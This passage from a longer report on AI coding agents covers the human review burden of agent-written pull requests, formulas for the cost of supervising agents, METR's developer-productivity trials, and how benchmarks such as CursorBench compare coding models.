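The company's experience also differs from the average in Chen and Stratton's data, where comments per change went up. Woodruff withdrew his claim that most teams respond to large amounts of code by approving it without much thought after reading their paper. The company's target may have contributed to its lighter review, because it rewarded merged pull requests, which careful review slows down. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so its experience shows what can happen under heavy use of agents, not what usually happens.

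### Open-source records disagree

Studies of public pull requests give conflicting impressions of how much work agents make for reviewers. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests, and that these needed about as much revision as human-written ones. This suggests that agents don't add much work per pull request.

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. It also describes a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. When there was a review, other automated tools did much of it, and the people involved were often steering the agent instead of giving an independent opinion.

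*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for those with detectable use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the others.

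The fall in the second group could mean that busy reviewers have less time for everyone's code. But the researchers could detect only AI use that left a trace, and the second group probably contains a growing amount of unmarked AI code.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the mix of projects. A hobbyist who works alone has nobody to review a pull request, while an organisation may require a review before every merge. Acceptance rates also depend on who submits the work. A maintainer who asks an agent for a change has already decided that the change is welcome.

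### Why merge times and comment counts mislead

These studies rely on GitHub's records, which don't include how long anyone spent reading the code. Say there are two fixes for the date-export bug. The first deletes one line and waits from Monday morning to Wednesday morning, when a maintainer reads it for ten minutes and merges it. The second rewrites the export module, and a maintainer starts reading it at once and merges it after 40 minutes. The first took much longer to merge, but the second needed four times as much human work.

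Some very quick merges involve no reading, but others follow a careful review that left no trace because the developer read the code in an editor before opening the pull request. A pull request with no recorded review may therefore have been checked too.

Comment counts are also a poor measure of review effort. A silent approval can follow half an hour of checking or a glance at the title, and a single comment might correct a spelling mistake or take an hour of investigation. Automated tools wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a researcher who didn't filter out those comments would have overestimated how much people discussed the code.

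The figures are hard to interpret even after filtering. At the same company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have had more to ask about, or they may have been slower to return to code they found tedious.

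### Who pays for the review?

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. 77.8% said they had to review more pull requests since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

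Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take over when a submission lacks a reason for the change, evidence that it works or a person who will look after it. For example, a pull request titled "Fix time zone handling" might touch a dozen files. The reviewer has to find out which customers saw a wrong date, why the code converted it twice and whether anyone tested the fix on a Berlin invoice. A submitter who knew the answers could have written them down in five minutes.

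Before starting a review, two-thirds of respondents now wait for the automated tests to pass, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% look for a known person who will maintain the code. About 65% are more likely to postpone or skip a pull request if its description is vague and generic. One respondent treats the code as the work of the person who submitted it, even if a model wrote it.

The survey also asked how likely reviewers were to accept a change without further explanation if its tests passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of the eight types of change.

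| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring that shouldn't change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The drop is largest for refactoring, presumably because the reviewer has to trust that nothing else changed. The survey somewhat overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written code always came second and mentioned human explanation. Reviewers wanted an explanation for security-sensitive code regardless of who wrote it.

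The survey responses are opinions and recollections, and people with strong feelings about AI-written code may have been more willing to answer. Rahman and colleagues also recruited some respondents from projects known to receive agent-written work. The survey is better evidence of why some reviews take so much effort than of how many reviewers have this problem.

Newcomers to open source may be worse off too. Several respondents said they had stopped writing long, educational comments when a submission looked like unedited AI output. A beginner who wrote the code by hand may therefore now get a checklist instead of the detailed explanation that beginners used to get. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 repositories in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

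Projects have started to write rules for AI-assisted contributions. A survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, found AI policies in 118. Most of these policies allow such contributions, but 74% require human involvement and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. These rules shift some of the review work back to contributors, although they can have an agent write any explanation.

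### Do AI reviewers reduce the burden?

Many companies now use AI to review code as well as write it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. About 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers see review as a bottleneck, but the results agree with Chen and Stratton's independent data on where the delays are.

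AI reviewers haven't removed those delays. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still wrote most of the reviews and comments, and approvals took longer than before. The published comparisons can't rule out that the delays would have been even worse without the tools.

An AI reviewer may save little time if a person still reads every patch. Suppose a first human review takes 20 minutes, and 40% of patches need a second one that takes 15 minutes. The average is 26 minutes per patch. If an AI reviewer catches half of the faults and the agent fixes them before the first human review, only 20% of patches need a second one, and the average falls to 23 minutes. That saves three minutes per patch, minus any time the person spends reading the AI reviewer's comments. These times are invented, but the first human review takes up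 most of the reviewing time whenever most patches pass the first time.

AI reviewers can also change what people look for. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), significantly more developers agreed than disagreed that their reviews had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents run an AI reviewer first so they can focus on these concerns. This could make human review more valuable without shortening it.

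The large savings come from skipping human review, as the company in He and colleagues' study did for about a third of its pull requests, but then the AI reviewer has to be good enough to work alone. Claude Opus 5.5 missed many of the apparently wrong patches in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, even at its highest effort setting. A reviewer that uses the same model as the coding agent may also make the same errors. If the agent wrongly exports due dates in universal time, a second copy of the model may well approve the change.

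### When can people skip the review?

Some companies have stopped reviewing code by hand. *Level Up!* describes firms, including StrongDM, that build software with little or no human involvement, and quotes an instruction in StrongDM's files: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Opponents want a person to remain accountable at every step. The paper notes that much of this debate rests on vendor claims and social media anecdotes.

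Neither rule suits every change. A human review saves time on average when

*r* < *p* × *d* × *c*

where *r* is the time the review takes, *p* is the chance that the patch contains a fault the tests missed, *d* is the chance that the reviewer finds it, and *c* is the human time the fault would otherwise cost. In the benchmark studies, between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that passed the tests behaved incorrectly, so *p* could be about 0.15. Suppose the reviewer finds half of the faults.

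- For a throwaway script, where a fault costs 20 minutes, a review is worth 1.5 minutes.
- For the date export, where a fault costs three hours of complaints and repairs, it is worth 13.5 minutes.
- For a patch that overwrites every stored due date, where a fault costs ten hours, it is worth 45 minutes.

Better models and better tests both lower *p*, so the amount of review worth doing should fall over time for ordinary changes. It won't fall as quickly for changes with expensive consequences. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. Otherwise the decision tends to depend on how busy the reviewers are that week.

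The rule also leaves out what reviewers learn, since reading a colleague's change is one of the main ways developers come to understand a system. Most reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from people who already knew the code. A team that stops reading changes to its export module can save a few minutes on every patch for a year, and then have nobody who knows the module well enough to review an important patch.

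## What does supervising an agent cost, and when does it save time?

An agent saves a developer time when supervising it takes less time than doing the task by hand. For small fixes it often doesn't, because the developer still has to write the request, read the patch and explain what is wrong with it. In METR's first randomised trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. Agents probably save such developers time now. METR tried to measure how much time they save, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

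### What the developer does

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own projects. Each developer worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents. The team used the sessions and diagrams to adapt an older theory of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, and arrived at seven stages of supervision. The table matches the parts of supervision cost to six of these stages.

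| Part of the cost | Example from the date-export bug | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Explaining that the export should match the invoice page | Plan |
| Watching | Reading the agent's commands as it looks for the time zone code | Monitor |
| Answering | Telling the agent whether the PDF export needs the same fix | Plan or Monitor |
| Reviewing | Reading the patch and exporting a New York and a Berlin invoice | Review |
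| Correcting | Reporting that Berlin dates are now wrong, or changing the line by hand | Teach or Manual Fix |
| Switching attention | Coming back from other work and remembering what the request was | Wait |
| Repairing faults found later | Correcting invoices after a customer complains | None |

The framework covers a task only until the developer accepts the result, so it has no stage for later repairs. In an optional stage called Update Assets, developers write lessons for next time, such as "use the existing date function", in a file that the agent reads.

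Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 were about reviewing, 204 about planning and 73 about watching the agent work. These counts reflect what developers discuss and don't measure how long each activity takes.

Developers on Reddit said they checked whether the agent had kept to the plan, whether the code was repetitive or overcomplicated, and whether they themselves still understood how the program worked. Many planned more thoroughly to try to save effort later, and some said a good plan let an agent run for days without interruption. Others made small edits by hand because typing the prompt would have taken longer. Park and colleagues didn't test whether any of these habits saves time overall.

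### A formula for human time

A simple model needs four quantities:

- *s* is the time the developer spends specifying the task.
- *r* is the time to review each attempt.
- *f* is the time to give feedback on each rejected attempt.
- *p* is the chance that an attempt is acceptable.

The developer always reviews the first attempt. There is a 1 − *p* chance of a second attempt, a (1 − *p*)² chance of a third, and so on, and these add up to an average of 1/*p* attempts. Every attempt except the last is a rejection, so the average number of rejections is 1/*p* − 1, or (1 − *p*)/*p*. The expected human time is therefore

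*H* = *s* + *r*/*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose the developer with the date-export bug needs 5 minutes to write the request, 15 to review each patch and 5 to explain each rejection, and half of the agent's attempts are acceptable. The agent then needs two attempts on average, one of which the developer rejects. The developer spends 5 + 30 + 5 = 40 minutes on average.

If using an agent to fix a bug takes 40 minutes of a developer's time, it wastes 15 minutes when the developer could fix the bug by hand in 25, and saves 20 minutes when fixing it by hand would take an hour. Using the agent on longer tasks doesn't always save more time, because the patches take longer to read and are more likely to be wrong.

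The table shows how the total changes with *p* while the other times stay the same.

| Chance that an attempt is acceptable | Expected human time |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes |
| 75% | 27 minutes |
| 100% | 20 minutes |

Raising the agent's success rate, *p*, from 25% to 50% saves 40 minutes, but raising it from 75% to 100% saves less than 7. Once an agent is usually right, a shorter patch saves more time than a higher success rate. With an agent that is always right, cutting the review from 15 minutes to 5 would halve the total time.

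The formula also shows when a more detailed request is worth writing. Five extra minutes of planning save time overall if they raise *p* from 50% to more than 57%. Notes for the agent can also save time, but only over many tasks. If the developer spends half an hour writing down the project's rules and this raises *p* from 50% to 55%, each task takes 3.6 minutes less, so the developer recovers the half hour by the ninth task.

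### When to stop correcting the agent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, however many have already failed. In practice, the agent is better at some tasks than others. Suppose that on half of a developer's tasks each attempt has an 80% chance of being acceptable, and on the other half it has a 20% chance. First attempts still succeed half the time. But the easy tasks take 25 minutes on average and the hard ones take 100, so the overall average is 62.5 minutes instead of 40.

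A failure therefore suggests that the task may be hard. In this example, the next attempt's chance of success falls from 50% to 32% after one failure and to 24% after two. If every task takes an hour by hand, a developer who takes over after the first rejection spends an average of 50 minutes (5 + 15 + 0.5 × 60). One who keeps sending the patch back spends an average of 62.5 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

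Repeated corrections can also make the work worse. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds on its earlier assumptions with each new fix. Another found it less tiring to write the code themselves than to keep prompting for the same result.

Corrections can also help, particularly if the request left something out. If the developer's first correction raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the expected time in the original example falls from 40 minutes to 32.5. Continuing makes sense after a misunderstanding that one sentence can clear up, but not after the agent has failed twice for no obvious reason.

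A person who takes over from an agent can start from its patch. The rough estimates in METR's 2025 comparison of tests and human review imply that starting from a test-passing patch would save about 52 minutes per task. Only 38% of attempts passed, so the average saving is about 20 minutes per attempt. If writing the request and reading the patch took as long as in the date-export example, they would use up those 20 minutes, and the agent would save no time overall.

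### Faults that the reviewer misses

Reviewers also accept some faulty patches. Let *p* now be the chance that an attempt is correct, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a faulty one, and *c* the time that a missed fault costs later. If the reviewer accepts every correct attempt, the chance of accepting any given attempt is

*a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

and the expected human time becomes

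*H* = *s* + *r*/*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)/*a* + *c*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/*a*

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of faulty patches, and a missed fault in the date export takes three hours to handle, including complaints and repairs. The reviewer then accepts 60% of attempts, and one in six accepted patches is faulty. Writing, reviewing and correcting take 33 minutes, and handling missed faults adds an average of 30, for a total of 63 minutes.

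The developer would see only the 33 minutes spent in the session, which is less than the 40 minutes a perfect reviewer would spend, because missing a fault ends the session sooner. Careless review can therefore look like a productivity gain until complaints arrive. If 5 more minutes per review raised the share of faults caught to 95%, the session would take 48 minutes, but the total would fall to 56 minutes.

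People write faulty code too, so a fair comparison must also count the time later spent on faults in work done by hand. If the fix takes an hour by hand and 5% of such fixes contain a similar fault, the average total is 69 minutes. The agent would then save 6 minutes with the quicker review and 13 with the more careful one.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR measured how long real tasks took with and without AI. It recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

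The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took an average of two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including any changes they made after a colleague's review. The reported time covers most of the time spent on supervision but leaves out the colleague's time and any faults found after the merge.

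Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most developers reported making major changes to its code.

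Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Developers expected too much of the AI, and they knew their code so well that the AI could add little. The AI was also unreliable, performed poorly on large projects and lacked information about the projects' unwritten rules. The evidence for any single cause is weak, partly because the study was small.

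The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. The result applies to experts working on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues say that AI might still have sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the trial also missed some kinds of work. The participant held back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and left out large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define.

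Even after many hours with the tools, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence. METR (2026) still ran one in May 2026, calling surveys a flawed but useful addition to other evidence.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. A negative number in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

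| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

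Both kinds of selection probably make the measured benefit too small, since the missing developers and tasks are the ones people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also had trouble saying how long the agent's task had taken. Some produced different work in the two conditions, such as more tests or documentation in one than in the other, so the times don't always cover the same amount of work.

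METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% speedup when the missing tasks and developers are given half of the weight and assumed to have large gains. The author deliberately chose values that favour a high speedup, so the estimate is a scenario rather than a best guess.

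METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving all developers the same assigned tasks. It could also have each developer do everything with AI or everything without it. Developers couldn't then hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect.

The tools in the second trial are now about a year old, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models have improved rapidly since then, so the 19% slowdown is poor evidence about current agents. The direction of change is fairly clear, but a company can't use these trials to predict how many hours an agent will save its developers.

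### Equal results at unequal cost

An average speedup can also hide large differences between sessions. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, compared the quality of what people produced with an AI to the effort the conversation took. They used 184 sessions of travel planning, table analysis and writing about related research, and collected another 42 in which people made charts from a dataset. A language model rated the quality of each result.

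They estimated the effort from the length of the conversation in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

*C* = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

The agent's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. A session in which the user writes 400 tokens and the agent writes 900 therefore costs 850. To compare sessions on the same kind of task, the team calculated

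*P* = *z*(*Q*) − *z*(*C*)

where *Q* is the quality rating and *z* means the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session scores well if its result is better than usual for the effort involved.

Among the travel plans with the highest quality ratings, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324, a roughly 70-fold range. On the other tasks too, sessions with equal ratings often differed in cost by a factor of ten or more. Users' own ratings weren't a reliable guide to which sessions had been productive, much as the developers in METR's study couldn't tell that AI had slowed them down.

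When the task was writing about related research, longer sessions tended to produce better results (correlation 0.55), while the best charts tended to come from shorter sessions. In the more productive sessions, the agent asked its questions earlier and the user spent less effort on corrections.

None of these tasks involved changing a software repository, and the cost measure would need to change to work for coding. A developer who tests a patch for ten minutes without typing adds nothing to *C*, while a long log that nobody reads adds a lot. Minutes of human time would be a better measure, though harder to collect.

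### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an estimate closer to *p*, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
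|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Suppose a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to specify for an agent, 30 to review each attempt and 10 for each round of feedback. If *p* is 23%, the expected human time is 179 minutes, so the agent saves almost nothing. If *p* rises to 46%, the expected time falls to 92 minutes, and the agent saves about an hour and a half.

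Unaided completion differs slightly from *p*, though, because a task isn't counted if a researcher steps in at all, even though one short correction may have been enough. In September, an earlier *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Agents therefore help with many tasks that they can't finish alone. But a researcher still has to check the work that an agent finishes unaided, and the completion rates don't include that time.

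The increase since March may not come entirely from better agents either. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A researcher who learns which tasks suit an agent will save time and see its success rate rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

### Running several agents at once

The formula counts only the time the developer spends working with the agent. It leaves out waiting, which is lost working time unless the developer does something useful meanwhile.

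Suppose each attempt at a task the size of the date export takes the agent 20 minutes. A task that needs two attempts then takes 40 minutes of human work and 40 minutes of waiting. A developer who does nothing else while waiting finishes six of these tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with eight by hand at an hour each, even though the agent cuts the human work per task by a third.

With a second agent, the developer can review one patch while the other agent works. If the developer needs 5 minutes to remember what each patch was about when returning to it, human time rises to 50 minutes per task, and the developer can finish at most 9.6 tasks a day. A third or fourth agent doesn't raise that limit, because the developer is already busy all day. It only adds patches to the queue, as happened with pull requests at companies. The developer can finish more tasks only by spending less time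 on each one.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running in parallel. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per day. A researcher who spent eight hours a day just supervising them could give each hour of agent work only about ten minutes of attention.

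OpenAI's September figures on parallel use also counted agents that other agents had started, so some of those agents need no direct supervision. Long running times don't show that the output was useful. According to The Rundown AI, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgment.

### Leaving an agent unattended

Watching an agent takes a lot of the developer's time. If the developer watched both 20-minute attempts in the date-export example from start to finish, human time would double from 40 minutes to 80. Stopping a bad attempt early might save a 15-minute review, but only half of the attempts are bad, so watching would save an average of at most 7.5 minutes per attempt.

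Supervising an agent is worth more time if it can do damage before anyone reviews its work. If it could overwrite every stored due date, and repairs would take ten hours, a 5% chance of preventing that would justify up to 30 minutes of supervision. Letting the agent work on a copy of the data would take even less time.

Long unattended runs can also make review harder, because the agent may build a large patch on a wrong assumption. Some developers in Park and colleagues' Reddit threads limit this risk by giving the agent small pieces of work and stating what counts as finished for each one. The date export, for example, could count as finished when the New York test passes and only the export file has changed. Others have software run the relevant test after every edit, or have a second agent watch whether the first gets stuck.

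Such checks let an agent reject its own failed attempts without taking the developer's time. If it tries ten patches overnight and hands over only one that passes the tests, the developer reviews one patch instead of ten. In the formula, *p* is then the chance that a patch is acceptable given that it passes the tests, which can be much higher than the chance that a first attempt is acceptable. The other nine patches still use computing power, and the median OpenAI researcher already used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices.

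## How should coding models be compared?

A team choosing a coding model should compare how much human time and computing each model requires per accepted change, on tasks like the team's own. Benchmark scores can narrow the choice, since a model that fails most clearly specified tasks probably won't do better with vague ones. The scores are seldom enough to choose between two leading models.

### What a benchmark score can settle

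A higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another if the gap is large, both models used the same scaffold, and the tasks resemble the team's work.

The gap needed to show that one model is better depends on how often the two models get different results. Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks. The first solves 60 that the second fails, and the second solves 45 that the first fails, so the first leads by 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about √(60 + 45) / 500, or 2 points. The 95% margin is about plus or minus 4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With 100 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would be about 9 points.

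Results also vary between runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, agents attempted each task three times, and 22.8% of the time these runs included both passes and failures. Changing the scaffold also made a large difference for some models. Kimi-K3 passed 39.3% of attempts in one scaffold and 30.9% in another, while GPT-5.5 varied by only about a point. An 8-point gap between the scores two companies announce could therefore come entirely from their scaffolds.

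Even a large gap in benchmark scores doesn't show how much time a team would save or which model suits its way of working. The models' ranking barely changed when RealSWE shortened the requests, but in UserSWE the top model depended on how many turns the agents had.

### When the less successful model saves more time

The supervision-cost formula from the previous section shows how a ranking by success rate can mislead. Take two invented models. Developers accept 70% of Model A's attempts, but its patches are long and take 25 minutes to review. They accept 60% of Model B's attempts, which take 15 minutes to review. With either model, writing the request takes 5 minutes and explaining each rejection takes another 5. The expected human time per task is:

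- Model A: 5 + 25/0.7 + 5 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 42.9 minutes
- Model B: 5 + 15/0.6 + 5 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 33.3 minutes

Model B fails more often but saves the developer about 9.5 minutes per task, because its patches are quicker to review. Model A would match it only if its success rate were 90% or its patches took about 18 minutes to review.

The comparison assumes that reviewers catch faults equally well in both models' patches. If a missed fault adds three hours of work, as in the date-export example, Model B loses its advantage once the share of its accepted patches with missed faults is about 5 percentage points higher than Model A's.

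The comparison should also include computing costs. If an hour of the developer's time costs $100, the 9.5 minutes that Model B saves are worth about $16. Model B is therefore cheaper unless its computing costs are over $16 higher per accepted change. An attempt that costs *k* dollars adds an average of *k*/*p* dollars per accepted change, since the team also pays for the rejected attempts.

### CursorBench: real requests, private tasks

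CursorBench, a benchmark from the company behind the Cursor code editor, is closer than most public benchmarks to the requests developers send. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. This gives the company a real request and a solution that a developer accepted. The sessions come from Cursor's own engineers, and many tasks use private code, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

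The requests are short but call for large changes. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of Cursor's own models, the median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart.

In one task, a developer complains that a job reported "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent gets this complaint, a link to the code and the production logs, which include unrelated warnings that could mislead it. The code looks fine, but a build tool translates one line in a way that makes the first attempt's error persist during later attempts. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes another task, which consists of an error trace and the word "fix". A third task tests whether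 the agent challenges a user who blames the wrong module.

Fixed tests would reject many valid answers to vague requests, so Cursor uses agents as graders. Jain calls them reliable but gives no figure for how often they agree with people. The public score covers only correctness, but Cursor also checks code quality and behaviour internally, including whether an agent leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.

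#### Does it match developers' experience?

Cursor supplements the benchmark with live experiments, in which it changes the agent for some users and compares the results. In one experiment, it removed the tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Such experiments can catch changes that graders approve of but developers dislike.

Jain claims that CursorBench rankings match these live results more closely than public benchmark rankings do. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from Cursor, and Jain describes the live measures only as a mix of interaction and output-quality signals. The benchmark and the live data also share a scaffold, so CursorBench may predict a model's performance better in Cursor than elsewhere.

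The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists ten models' scores on CursorBench and the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual. The two benchmarks rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87 between the rankings. They differ mainly in the gaps between scores. The seven models from companies other than Cursor span 28 points on CursorBench and 12 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Wider gaps make models easier to tell apart, but those differences may not matter to developers.

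#### Scores and prices

The table shows some of the 53 entries on Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1, as of 1 December 2026. Each entry is a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how much computing the model uses.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
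| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 57.7% | $3.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 54.5% | $3.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 53.4% | $4.26 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Haiku 5.5 matches Grok 4.7 on the leaderboard at about a ninth of the cost. The leaderboard includes a warning that small differences may not be meaningful, but it doesn't give error margins or the number of tasks.

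The highest effort setting isn't always worth paying for. Suppose Fable 5.2's scores were the chances that a developer accepts an attempt, and the other times were the same as for Model B. Raising the effort from low to max would save about 5 minutes per accepted change and add about $70 in computing, so it would pay off only if the developer's time cost nearly $900 an hour. If each review took an hour, it would break even at about $270 an hour.

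Scores from different versions of CursorBench aren't comparable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) gives scores of 70.8% for Grok 4.6 and 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.2. The same models at the same settings score 44.3% and 40.9% on version 4.1. Both scores fell by about 26 points, but the gap between them hardly changed.

#### The owner's interest

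In its article, Anthropic calls Cursor an unusually neutral judge because it supports every major model. But Cursor was already building its own models at the time, and in August 2026 Cursor (2026) announced that it had been acquired by SpaceX, which also owns xAI, the maker of Grok. A week later, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted Grok 4.6's first place on CursorBench. The editor is now called Grok Build, although Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that it keeps Cursor's scaffold.

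Cursor no longer supports every major model either. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would withdraw its models, with a proposed cut-off in November. The leaderboard lists no GPT-6 model, so it can't help a buyer considering GPT-6 Astra, which came second in FrontierCode 2.0.

The current ranking doesn't obviously favour the owner, since Grok's best entry is in 22nd place. A subtler problem is that Cursor tracks its own models' CursorBench results during training. Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, scored 25 points higher than K2.5 on CursorBench but only 1 to 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on whose figure for K2.5 is used. The training may have improved Composer 2 at the kind of work CursorBench represents, or mainly at CursorBench itself. Outsiders can't check which, because the tasks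 are private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes CursorBench results, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard.

### Other ways to compare models

A company that doesn't want to rely on a vendor's ranking has several options.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from the company's own requests | Success on requests exactly as developers typed them | Engineers to build it and keep rebuilding it | Leaves out vague requests and work that tests can't check |
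| Replaying the team's past tasks | Success on the team's own work, with the full requirements | Computing, plus some review by the original developers | Removes the need to work out what the developer wants |
| Side-by-side voting | Which of two results people prefer | Hundreds of votes for each pair of models | Favours qualities that people notice quickly |
| Randomised trial within the company | Human time and results in real work | Weeks of work, and a worse tool for some developers | Small trials miss real differences, and results may not apply elsewhere |

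#### REAP

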